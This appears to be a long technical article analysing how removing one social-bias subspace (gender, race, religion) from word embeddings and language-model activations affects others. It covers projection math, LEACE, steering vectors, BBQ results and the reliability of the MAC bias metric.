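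Even a stronger association between one group and hostile words has little effect on the angle between the gender and race directions. Suppose the direction from men to women and the direction from White to Black people each have a cosine of 0.2 with a direction from friendly to hostile words. If they have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is less than the chance variation between random directions in 300 dimensions. For their cosine with each other to reach 0.2, each would need a cosine of about 0.45 with the hostility direction.

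Hostility is easier to measure directly. One can choose hostile and friendly words unrelated to social groups and compute how close each group's words are to them. One can then use the frequency formula to calculate how much of the overlap disappears when the hostility direction is removed. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It compares sentences about social groups with positive and negative sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy" and "This person is unreliable". If several devalued groups were closer to the negative sentences than other groups were, that would be evidence of shared hostility, whatever the angles between the group directions.

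The results for toxicity classifiers don't fit generalized prejudice neatly either. Correcting for gender lowered the racial bias score from 65.98 to 47.79 and the religious bias score from 41.16 to 26.54. But correcting for religion slightly raised the racial bias score, from 65.98 to 66.53, and the gender bias score, from 10.36 to 11.26. Correlations and cosines are symmetric, so neither can explain by itself why correcting for gender reduced religious bias but correcting for religion did not reduce gender bias.

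### Directions in language models

Language models also represent text as vectors, called activations, and researchers compute two kinds of bias direction from them. The first runs between groups, for instance from sentences about men to sentences about women. The second runs between prejudiced and unprejudiced text about the same group. The second kind could capture hostility common to different prejudices, which the first kind mostly cancels out.

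In 2024, Lu and Rimsky found that the directions separating stereotyped from non-stereotyped text were much more similar across bias categories in a chat-tuned Llama 2 than in its base model. In the chat-tuned model, the cosine between the gender and race directions was near 0.8.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for prejudice in nine categories, including gender, race, religion, nationality and disability. They used versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of prompts with the same request, one telling the model to be very accepting and the other telling it to be very prejudiced. Each category's vector is the first principal component of the differences in activations between the paired prompts. Adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs changes its answers.

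Siddique and colleagues show the cosines between the nine vectors as heatmaps, without numbers. In Mistral, the gender and sexuality vectors are most similar to each other in the middle layers, as are the race and nationality vectors. They consider the middle layers the most sensible because related categories are similar there. That is a reasonable way to choose where to intervene, but the similarity is weak evidence that related biases share a direction, because they chose the layers partly by looking for it.

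The prompts could also make the vectors similar. All nine contrast an accepting attitude with a prejudiced one. An automatic search tried 50 combinations of wording and requests for each category, and some of the requests were unrelated to it, such as writing a mystery story set in an amusement park. Two vectors might be close because the search chose similar prompts for both. Random directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016, so even slight similarities in wording could raise a cosine above chance. A better baseline would be a vector from the same template with an unrelated contrast, such as cheerful and gloomy.

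Siddique and colleagues also tested whether a vector for one category reduces bias in others. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to give stereotyped answers. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, on questions that combine race and gender:

| Vector added | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 80.0 | 86.6 |
| Gender | 70.8 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
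| Race | 68.4 | 84.4 | 90.2 |
| Religion | 64.6 | 87.5 | 86.3 |
| Disability | 71.7 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| Average of all nine | 64.5 | 87.3 | 89.3 |

In Mistral, the disability vector helped more with these questions than the gender or race vector did. A shared representation of bias could explain such broad transfer, but a simpler explanation is that the vectors make a model choose "Can't answer" more often. That would raise scores in every category, because many BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer. In one example, the police stop a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the question is who was driving. Llama chose David Li without a vector and "Can't answer" with one. BBQ also has questions whose text does give the answer. Scoring those separately would help test the simpler explanation, because choosing "Can't answer" more often would lower the score there.

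Averaging the nine vectors gave the best overall BBQ scores. In Mistral, accuracy was 53.6% without a vector, 65.5% on average with a single vector and 69.3% with the average of all nine. Siddique and colleagues think that averaging strengthens a general component of bias. But the average would contain part of each vector even if they had nothing in common. If the mean cosine between pairs of the nine unit vectors is $c$, their cosine with the average is typically about

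$$\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{9}} .$$

The cosine between each of the nine directions and their average is 0.33 when all nine are orthogonal and 0.75 when the cosine between each pair, $c$, is 0.5. The average could therefore work across categories even if they have no direction in common.

Another result is evidence against a single shared direction. When Siddique and colleagues pooled the prompt pairs from all nine categories and computed one vector, Mistral's accuracy fell to 40.5%, below its score without any vector. If the nine vectors had been nearly parallel, the pooled vector should have been close to their average and worked about as well as they did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because PCA can return a component with either sign, and a reversed vector would also lower the score.

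*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, which measures shared neurons instead of angles, also gives each category's average overlap in three models. The averages were 34.5%, 44.4% and 36.5% for gender and 22.4%, 48.6% and 50.5% for religion. The paper proposes that models represent other biases largely through neurons for gender, nationality and class. But religion had a higher average overlap than gender in two of the three models, so the ranking of categories depends on the model.

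Shared neurons also don't imply a small angle. If one bias direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and another is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, both use the same two neurons equally, but the directions are orthogonal.

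## What does removing one subspace do to another?

Removing one bias direction from a word vector changes the vector's component along another by an amount that depends only on the angle between the two directions and the vector's components along them.

### Two directions

Let $a$ and $b$ be two bias directions of length 1 with cosine $c=a\cdot b$, and let $x$ be a word vector. Removing $a$ gives $x_1=x-(a\cdot x)a$. This vector has no component along $a$, but its component along $b$ has changed too:

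$$b\cdot x_1=b\cdot x-c\,(a\cdot x).$$

Removing $b$ next gives $x_2=x_1-(b\cdot x_1)b$. Nothing is left along $b$, but there is again a component along $a$:

$$a\cdot x_2=-c\,\bigl(b\cdot x-c\,(a\cdot x)\bigr).$$

Its size is $c$ times whatever the second step subtracted. If $c=0$, nothing returns and the order makes no difference.

For example, let $a$ = (1, 0), $b$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (1, 1). The directions are 53° apart and $c$ is 0.6.

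| Removed so far | Vector | Component along $a$ | Component along $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| $a$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a$, then $b$ | (−0.48, 0.36) | −0.48 | 0 |
| $b$ | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.16 | 0 |
| $b$, then $a$ | (0, −0.12) | 0 | −0.096 |

The two orders give such different results because $x$ is only 8° from $b$. Removing $b$ first takes out nearly all of $x$, leaving little for the second step to subtract.

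The effect is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular. With $b$ = (0.1, 0.995), which is 84° from $a$, removing $a$ and then $b$ leaves −0.0995 along $a$, and removing them in the opposite order leaves −0.089 along $b$. In general, the component that returns along the first direction removed is at most $c\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the length of $x$ (taking $c$ as positive).

Suppose the gender and race directions have a cosine of 0.2, and an occupation word still has a race component of 0.08 after gender removal. Removing race would then give the word a gender component of −0.016. In magnitude, that is a fifth of the average gender component Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations, which was also 0.08.

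The new gender component comes from the race direction, which lies partly along the gender direction. Removing race therefore gives a gender component to a word that had none, such as (0, 1). It does not restore the original gender component, because two words that differ only along $a$ become identical when $a$ is removed and stay identical afterwards. A bias score based on $a$ still counts the new component as gender bias.

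Hard debiasing also rescales each neutral word to length 1, which turns (−0.48, 0.36) into (−0.8, 0.6) and enlarges the returned component. The rescaling has a smaller effect in a real embedding, where most of a word's length lies outside the two directions.

### Repeating the cycle or removing both at once

Removing $a$ and then $b$ a second time turns (−0.48, 0.36) into (−0.173, 0.130). Each round after the first multiplies the remaining component along $a$ by $c^2$, which is 0.36 here, so the component goes from −0.48 to −0.17, −0.06 and then −0.02. With $c$ = 0.1, the second round reduces the component from −0.0995 to −0.001.

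Mathematicians call this procedure alternating projections. *The Method of Alternating Projections* (Ginat, 2018) illustrates it with two paperclips that divide a string into three sections. Folding the right end over to the left clip and sliding the right clip to the fold makes the middle and right sections equal. Doing the same from the left makes the left and middle sections equal but partly undoes the first step. The directions of the two differences being removed are 60° apart, so $c^2$ is a quarter and the error shrinks fourfold per round. After three rounds on a one-meter string, the left clip is within 1.1 cm of the one-third mark.

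One can also remove both directions in a single step, by subtracting the projection of $x$ onto the span of $a$ and $b$. This requires an orthonormal basis, so the part of $b$ along $a$ has to come out first:

$$b'=\frac{b-c\,a}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

In the example, $b'$ is (0, 1). Subtracting the word's components along $a$ and $b'$ leaves (0, 0), because the two directions span the whole plane. If the word had a third coordinate, as in (1, 1, 1), the result would be (0, 0, 1). *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) uses the same construction to remove several concepts from an image generator, assuming that no concept vector is a linear combination of the others. The formula also magnifies errors in $b$ when $a$ and $b$ are almost parallel. At $c$ = 0.99 it divides by 0.14, which makes those errors about seven times larger.

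Subtracting both $(a\cdot x)a$ and $(b\cdot x)b$ from the original vector without this correction removes the overlap twice. The result, (−0.84, −0.12), has components of −0.84 along $a$ and −0.6 along $b$. This could affect the joint debiasing of Cheng, Ge and Liu. They put the basis vectors for gender, race and religion into one list and describe no step that makes the list orthogonal, but their projection formula is correct only for an orthonormal basis.

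The disturbance to the second category is avoidable. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) derives a correction that sets one concept's score to zero and preserves the others. For two directions it is

$$x'=x-(a\cdot x)\,\frac{a-c\,b}{1-c^2}.$$

In the example, this gives (0, 1.75), which has no component along $a$ and keeps the original 1.4 along $b$. But it moves the word farther, by 1.25 instead of 1.

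Sequential debiasing can also avoid the problem if researchers estimate the second direction after removing the first. If gender removal has already neutralized the words that define race, the differences between those words have no gender component. The new race direction is therefore orthogonal to gender, whatever the original angle was, and removing it does not reintroduce a gender component. The angles in the original embedding predict interference between neutralizing steps only if researchers estimated both subspaces from that embedding.

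### From directions to subspaces

Principal angles reduce the problem for subspaces to separate problems for pairs of directions, because each principal vector of one subspace is orthogonal to every principal vector of the other except its partner. The formulas above therefore apply to each pair, where $c$ is the cosine of that pair's angle.

If the gender plane is spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the race plane by $0.5e_1+0.866e_3$ and $e_4$, their principal angles are 60° and 90°. Removing gender from (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1, 1), and removing race then gives (−0.433, 0, 0.25, 0). The second step reintroduces a gender component along $e_1$, which is at 60° to $0.5e_1+0.866e_3$, but none along $e_2$, which is orthogonal to the race plane.

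| Cosine | Angle | Most that can return, as a share of the word's length | Extra rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.48 | 3 |
| 0.707 | 45° | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 115 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 | None |

Removing one subspace interferes with removing another when their directions overlap only partly, and the interference is greatest at 45°. A line that both subspaces share exactly causes no interference, as in the last row, because the first removal deletes everything along that line and leaves nothing there for the second to subtract.

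*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes linear debiasing methods, including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, as products of projection matrices. In general, the order of the matrices in a product matters. Two projections commute, meaning that the order makes no difference, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. Bauschke, Bello Cruz and colleagues (2013), in *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas–Rachford algorithm for subspaces*, state the condition in terms of the Friedrichs angle. This is the smallest principal angle that is not zero, as Reich and Zalas (2023), in *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces*, note. If its cosine is $c_F$, then after $n$ rounds the result of sequential removal differs from that of joint removal by at most

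$$c_F^{\,2n-1}$$

times the length of the word vector, and some vector reaches this limit. The angle is the same whether one measures it between the removed subspaces or between the subspaces that remain.

No such exact formula exists for three or more subspaces, according to *Ritt operators and convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2015). Individual cases are easy to compute. Suppose the gender, race and religion directions all have cosines of 0.2 with each other, and a word has a component of 0.1 along each. Removing them in that order leaves −0.029 along gender, −0.013 along race and 0 along religion. The category removed first has the largest remaining component in magnitude because both later removals change it.

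That is the reverse of the interference Cheng, Ge and Liu set out to explain, in which MAC scores worsened for the category removed last. Neutralizing leaves the stereotype words with no component in the last subspace, so a returning component cannot be the cause. Equalizing the group words is a more plausible cause.

### Do opposite directions cancel?

The example confirms that removals cannot cancel out for the reason Cheng, Ge and Liu suggested, which is that subspaces are "positioned in opposite directions". Replacing $b$ with $-b$ changes $c$ to −0.6 and $b\cdot x$ to −1.4, but the component that returns along $a$ is still 0.6 × (−1.4 + 0.6) = −0.48, so directions 127° apart interfere as much as directions 53° apart.

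A second projection cannot fully undo the first, either. A projection never lengthens a vector, and after both removals the part of the word vector within the span of $a$ and $b$ is at most $c$ times its original length.

Removing one bias can still make another worse. The word (1, −1) has a component of 1 along $a$ and −0.2 along $b$, and removing $a$ changes the latter to −0.8. Whether this happens on average depends on the correlation between the words' scores on the two directions. If both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$, removing $a$ changes the variance along $b$ from 1 to

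$$1-2c\rho+c^2 .$$

With $c$ = 0.6, the new variance is 0.64 for a correlation of 0.6, 1.36 for a correlation of 0 and 2.08 for a correlation of −0.6. So removing gender reduces racial bias if the correlation between the scores has the same sign as $c$ and is strong enough, and otherwise increases it. This is the closest true version of the claim about opposite directions. It also doesn't depend on the sign of $b$, because flipping $b$ changes the signs of both $c$ and $\rho$.

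A vector's sign matters when it is added instead of projected out. In experiments by Siddique and colleagues, adding a vector made a language model's answers less biased, and adding its negative would make them more biased. Vectors that point in opposite directions also cancel when added. *CASteer* (2025), a method for removing content from image generators, averages the vectors for seven kinds of harmful content, including hate, violence and self-harm, so any opposing parts of those vectors cancel.

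Averaging is especially risky for PCA components because their signs are arbitrary. In the example, the average of $a$ and $b$ is (0.8, 0.4), while the average of $a$ and $-b$ is (0.2, −0.4). These two averages are at right angles, as they would be for any $a$ and $b$ of equal length. Cheng, Ge and Liu considered averaging the bias subspaces but combined their basis vectors instead, because averaging might lose information specific to each category.

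### Correlated information and LEACE

Projecting out one of two orthogonal directions does not change the scores on the other, but those scores can still reveal what was removed. In the earlier four-word example of orthogonal directions with correlated scores, each word's score on $b$ has the same sign as its original score on $a$, so anyone with the scores on $b$ can recover that sign after $a$ is removed.

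Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed a method to prevent this using the covariance of the data and labelled examples, such as words marked as leaning female or male. They prove that linear classifiers can predict the label no better than a constant guess if and only if every labelled group has the same mean vector. In the four-word example, the words that lean one way along $a$ have the mean (2, 0) and the others have (−2, 0). Removing $a$ changes these means to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which still differ. Removing (1, 0), the direction of the difference between the original means, makes them equal.

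An ordinary projection along the difference $d$ between two group means is thus enough to defeat linear classifiers. LEACE does the same with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by the average squared distance they move. It whitens the data, projects out the difference there, and reverses the whitening. With $\mu$ as the overall mean and $S$ as the covariance matrix, the result for two groups is

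$$x'=x-d\;\frac{d^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top S^{-1}d}.$$

LEACE moves every vector along $d$, as ordinary projection does, but it uses the other coordinates to decide how far. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate is unrelated to the group, and the second is the first plus 1 for group A or minus 1 for group B:

| Group | Original | Ordinary projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
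| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods make the groups indistinguishable. The average squared change is 2 for ordinary projection and 1 for LEACE, because LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that is predictable from the first.

The guarantee still holds after later linear steps, because if a matrix $P$ sends the difference between two group means to zero, then so does $QP$ for any matrix $Q$. Removing race afterwards may create a new component along the old gender direction, but no linear classifier can use it to predict the gender labels. Fitting LEACE for one label and then fitting it for a second on the output gives the same result, in either order, as erasing both labels together.

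LEACE depends less on arbitrary features of the embedding than ordinary projection does. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure that repeatedly fits a classifier and projects out its direction. Slanting the coordinates loses no information, but it increased the number of rounds needed from one to two. Using the covariance to define right angles avoids this, but they caution that covariance is one of many possible choices of geometry, and that there is no special reason to think it captures meaning better than the others.

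Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies represented by the language model BERT. After they erased gender, linear classifiers could predict it no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their actual profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the erased vectors.

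A likely reason is that equal means overall do not imply equal means within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, an eraser that equalizes the overall means for one label must either destroy all linear information about the other or leave differences within the other label's groups. They studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE erased tube status, tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

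For example, suppose 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and one coordinate is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. The coordinate's mean is 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the rest. If an edit equalizes these means but keeps the difference of 1 between diagnoses, patients with a tube end up 0.6 lower than other patients with the same diagnosis, so the edited coordinate shows who has a tube.

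The same conflict arises when erasing race from first names while keeping gender, if the lists of names for each race contain different shares of male names. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to preserve the covariance with a second label, but the conflict remains when the labels are associated. The nonlinear method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) has a similar limitation. Erasing a concept damaged a related feature more as the dependence between them grew, while unrelated features remained almost perfectly recoverable.

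LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit it. Fitting LEACE on short word lists is therefore unreliable, because a few dozen names give poor estimates of the group means and covariance in 300 dimensions.

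## What happened when researchers removed gender, race and religion bias in different orders?

Cheng, Ge and Liu found that order matters a great deal, and that debiasing worked less well for the categories removed later. If removals interfere because two bias subspaces partly overlap, the category removed first should be the one affected, since the later removal gives neutral words a new component in the first category's subspace.

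### The Reddit experiments

The researchers trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit posts and comments. For each category they kept two principal components and applied hard debiasing, either to the original embedding or to one they had already debiased for another category. They averaged five runs and scored the results with MAC, where a higher value means less bias.

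| Category scored | Other category | Untreated | Only the other removed | Only this one removed | The other, then this one | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Gender | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Race | Religion | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| Religion | Gender | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.941 |
| Religion | Race | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.940 |
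| Gender | Race | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| Gender | Religion | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.790 |

When race bias was removed second, its entire improvement disappeared. Religion lost about 92% of its improvement in second place, and gender lost 57%. Results were no worse when a bias was removed third than when it was removed second. Gender scored 0.655 after religion and race, race scored 0.891 after religion and gender, and religion scored 0.865 after gender and race.

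These scores show what happened to the last category in each sequence, but not what happened to the first. Cheng, Kim and Liu filled that gap in their study of the same corpus. They tried every order of the three categories and published the two with the best results:

| Order | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.623 | 0.892 | 0.859 | 2.374 |
| Religion, race, gender | 0.656 | 0.888 | 0.937 | 2.481 |
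| Race, religion, gender | 0.654 | 0.929 | 0.868 | 2.451 |

The researchers noted that the category debiased first came out best. In the first sequence, religion kept the score it gets when debiased alone, even after two more rounds of debiasing. Religion gains the most from being debiased first (about 0.07, compared with 0.04 for gender and 0.03 for race), which is enough to explain why the best total came from an order that starts with religion.

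The five runs are weak evidence of how much these scores would vary, because Cheng, Ge and Liu probably ran the same calculation five times on the same vectors. Their untreated scores match those of Manzini and colleagues to three decimal places. According to the Manzini group's code repository, *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, those published results came from only one of the five trained embeddings it contains. Five separately trained embeddings would be unlikely to average to the same three numbers. Cheng, Ge and Liu's significance tests compare distances between words in an embedding, so they don't show whether the order effect would appear in another embedding.

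### Why overlap is an unlikely cause

Removing bias for a single category gives further evidence against much overlap. Race debiasing alone improves the race score by 0.033. If the gender subspace contained much of what race debiasing removes, gender debiasing should produce part of that improvement, but it changed the race score by only 0.002. Cheng, Ge and Liu expected this, because hard debiasing and MAC both use fixed word lists, and the lists for different categories have no words in common. But if gender debiasing leaves the race-related words unchanged, race debiasing afterwards should start from the same vectors as it does alone and reach a race score of 0.925, whereas it reached 0.892.

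Religion scored 0.865 whether gender, race or both were removed before it, and gender scored 0.654 or 0.655 whatever was removed before it. The damage therefore seems to depend on a category being removed later, rather than on which pair is involved. If overlap caused the damage, it should also vary between pairs, because Cheng, Ge and Liu reported different angles for different pairs.

If Cheng, Ge and Liu estimated each subspace again before removing it, the second could be orthogonal to the first, which would make overlap an even less likely cause. They describe applying hard debiasing to the already debiased embedding, which suggests that they did, but they don't say so.

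### Equalizing and exempted words

Equalizing is an obvious suspect, since it moves the group words that MAC uses. But it often cannot change the average. Suppose the group words in a set have length 1 and mean $\mu$, and $a$ is a stereotype word after neutralizing. Before equalizing, the average cosine between $a$ and the group words is $\mu\cdot a$. Equalizing gives every group word the same component outside the subspace, $\mu-\mu_B$, so the average becomes

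$$(\mu-\mu_B)\cdot a=\mu\cdot a,$$

because $a$ has no component in the subspace. Equalizing makes the individual cosines equal without changing their average. It can change MAC if the score uses only some of the words in an equalized set, or if some stereotype words escaped neutralizing. Manzini and colleagues equalized their defining sets, but these need not match the lists they used for MAC.

Another possibility is that debiasing for one category damages the group words of another. Hard debiasing exempts a category's own group words from neutralizing, but WEFE's version exempts only the defining words for the current category. A round for race would therefore neutralize *he* and *she* along the race subspace, which could upset the balance that an earlier gender round had given them. But this would hurt the category that was debiased first, and that category did well.

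### Vector length as a possible cause

Vector length may be a better explanation. MAC uses cosines, which ignore length, but PCA gives more weight to longer vectors. If race bias is removed first, the race words still have their original word2vec lengths. If gender bias is removed first, the race words are treated as neutral words, and neutralizing rescales them to length 1. This step barely changes the race MAC, but it changes the input to the next PCA.

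This matters because of what the words in a defining set share. For two group words $x$ and $y$,

$$(x-y)\cdot(x+y)=\lVert x\rVert^2-\lVert y\rVert^2 .$$

If the two word vectors have the same length, their difference is orthogonal to their sum, so the bias direction contains nothing the two words share. If one vector is longer, the direction includes some of what they share. Removing that direction then makes neutral words less similar to both group words, which lowers the bias measured by MAC.

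For example, suppose *she* is (0.8, 0.6, 0), *he* is (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and a neutral word, *teacher*, is (0, 0.8, 0.6). *Teacher* has a cosine of 0.48 with both, so there is no gender bias to remove, and MAC is 0.52. The gender direction is (1, 0, 0), and hard debiasing changes nothing. If *he* is made three times as long, the cosines stay the same, but the gender direction becomes (0.936, −0.351, 0). If hard debiasing uses this direction but rescales *he* to length 1 before equalizing, MAC rises to 0.56, which counts as an improvement even though *teacher* was equally close to both words from the start.

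Length could explain why removing a category first works better, why it doesn't matter which category was removed before it, and why removing it third is no worse than removing it second. It could also explain why removing two categories at once usually works as well as removing one alone, since both subspaces then come from the original vectors.

This is only a hypothesis, and it depends on whether the vectors already had length 1 when Cheng, Ge and Liu first ran PCA, which neither paper specifies. It would be easy to test, because WEFE already rescales vectors before it estimates the subspace, and Manzini and colleagues' trained embeddings are public. One could scale every vector in the Reddit embedding to length 1 and then debias for race alone. If length is the cause, the score should stay near 0.892 instead of rising to 0.925. That result would also mean that much of the improvement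 reported for single categories came from differences in length.

Some evidence of an order effect doesn't depend on MAC. Cheng, Ge and Liu listed the top five analogies between *man* and *woman* after each treatment. After debiasing for gender alone, all five paired *man* and *woman* with the same word, such as *manager*. After debiasing for religion and then gender, one of the five paired *man* with *chairman* and *woman* with *secretary*. One analogy is weak evidence, and a change in vector length could also have caused it by changing the gender subspace.

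### What MAC rewards

MAC can also fall when debiasing works. In the earlier example, *nurse* had cosines of 0.864 with *she* and −0.096 with *he*, which gives a MAC of 0.616. Hard debiasing made both cosines 0.48, which is exactly what it should do, but it lowered MAC to 0.52. For a single pair of group words with length 1, neutralizing a stereotype word of length 1 divides its average cosine by

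$$\sqrt{1-(a\cdot g)^2},$$

where $a$ is the original stereotype word and $g$ is the bias direction. If the average cosine is positive, removing a larger bias therefore lowers MAC by more. With several pairs MAC can rise, because the shared direction need not be orthogonal to the mean of every pair.

Schröder and colleagues proved more general results. They call a score trustworthy if it gives its no-bias value exactly when every word is equally similar to all the groups. MAC fails this test. It is also insensitive to what they call skew, where words lean towards the same group on average, and stereotype, where different words lean towards different groups. MAC may indicate bias simply because all the vectors in an embedding are close together.

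They then tested the scores on language models with known biases. They fine-tuned 330 versions of BERT on sentences about occupations, and controlled how often each occupation appeared with male or female pronouns. A useful score should be higher for occupations with more lopsided pronouns. The average correlation was about 0.4 for WEAT's word-level score, 0.1 for direct bias and roughly 0 for MAC. Yet MAC was the most stable score when they dropped half of the occupations at random, so its stability is not evidence that it measures bias.

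BERT's vectors differ from word2vec's, so the correlations may not carry over to the Reddit embedding, though the proofs apply to it. The order of debiasing changed the MAC scores, which measure the average distance between group words and stereotype words, but these scores don't show whether the order made the embedding more or less biased.

### Removing all the subspaces at once

For joint debiasing, Cheng, Ge and Liu removed the components for all the categories together. With two categories this matched or beat sequential debiasing in every comparison. With three the results were mixed:

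| Category scored | Untreated | Debiased alone | Last of three | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.794 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.880 (not significant) |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.930 |

The researchers concluded that joint debiasing removes more total bias than debiasing each category alone. It did, but the gain for gender was larger than the total gain, so race and religion combined did worse than when each was debiased alone. Race also ended up with a lower score than it had before any debiasing.

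It's also unclear what the reported angles predict for the gender score. Adding race to the removal left the score at 0.695, while adding religion raised it to 0.790. If gender is closer to race than to religion, adding race could be expected to affect the gender score more, but it could also affect it less, because when two subspaces overlap heavily, removing one already removes much of the other.

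Joint removal uses six directions, two for each of the three categories. If the embedding has 50 dimensions, removing six random directions would typically raise the gender score to only about 0.65, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the score of 0.794. The lack of an orthogonalizing step might matter. One could test this by repeating the joint removal with an orthonormal basis and comparing the result with random word lists treated the same way.

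Neither sequential nor joint debiasing made the embedding much less useful. Cheng, Ge and Liu tested the debiased embeddings on recognizing names, labelling parts of speech and dividing sentences into phrases, and found no significant differences in performance.

### Toxicity classifiers

In the same study, correcting a toxicity classifier for bias in one category often reduced bias in the others. Cheng, Ge and Liu used a dataset of 403,957 comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. They trained each classifier under constraints instead of removing directions. The constraints limit how far each group's rates of false positives (harmless comments the classifier flags) and false negatives (toxic comments it misses) can be from the overall rates. The bias score adds up these gaps across groups, so a lower score is better.

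| Corrected for | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 | 117.50 | 85.07% |
| Gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 | 79.86 | 89.83% |
| Race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 | 82.31 | 89.50% |
| Religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 | 104.20 | 89.36% |

Correcting for gender reduced religious bias almost as much as correcting for religion did, perhaps partly because the classifier became more accurate overall. Only 11.4% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 88.6% accurate. The uncorrected classifier was less accurate than that, probably because it flagged too many harmless comments. Flagging fewer of these would lower the false-positive rate for every group and could narrow the gaps between groups. But this can't be the whole explanation, because correcting for religion raised accuracy about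 as much without reducing racial bias.

Correcting for all three categories at once gave a total bias of 30.65, but the drop from 117.50 doesn't show how much bias the joint correction removed. Cheng, Ge and Liu used a different metric for classifiers corrected for several categories. The individual metric compares each group with all comments, while the joint metric compares it with comments about the same category. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments overall, 20% of those about Black people and 18% of those about White people. On the individual metric, the false-positive gaps for race are 15 and 13 points, or 28 in total. If the rate for all comments about race is 19%, the gaps on the joint metric are 1 point each, or 2 in total. Measuring the joint correction's effect would require a joint score for the uncorrected classifier, which the paper doesn't give.

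The classifiers corrected for two categories can be compared with each other, because they share the joint metric:

| Corrected for | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 6.98 | 8.28 | 22.13 | 37.40 |
| Gender and religion | 6.13 | 5.97 | 22.88 | 34.98 |
| Race and religion | 4.44 | 5.98 | 22.37 | 32.79 |
| All three | 5.65 | 4.72 | 20.29 | 30.65 |

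Among the first three classifiers, the bias score for each category is lowest in the classifier that was not corrected for that category. Some of these differences are tiny, and the scores are averages of five runs with no indication of how much the runs varied. Still, the scores give little reason to think that a constraint mainly reduces bias in the category it targets.

Debiasing the word vectors themselves did little to reduce bias in toxicity detection. When Cheng, Kim and Liu gave a classifier sequentially debiased embeddings, its gender bias fell by 0.04 from 1.27, while its racial bias rose by 0.04 from 0.64 and its religious bias by 0.05 from 0.37. These scores are on a different scale from MAC, but the changes are small compared with the starting values, so an improvement in MAC does not guarantee a fairer classifier.

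### Iterative nullspace projection

Order also mattered in an experiment with a different removal method. *Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds bias directions by training classifiers instead of running PCA on defining sets. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, such as gender, from the word vectors. It then projects the word vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of all vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero. This removes the information that the classifier used. A new classifier may still predict gender from other directions, so INLP repeats these steps until classifiers can no longer predict gender well.

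When an attribute has two groups, each round of debiasing removes one direction, so thirty rounds can remove thirty directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) warn that using many rounds raises the risk of damaging other information, and they propose a single projection instead.

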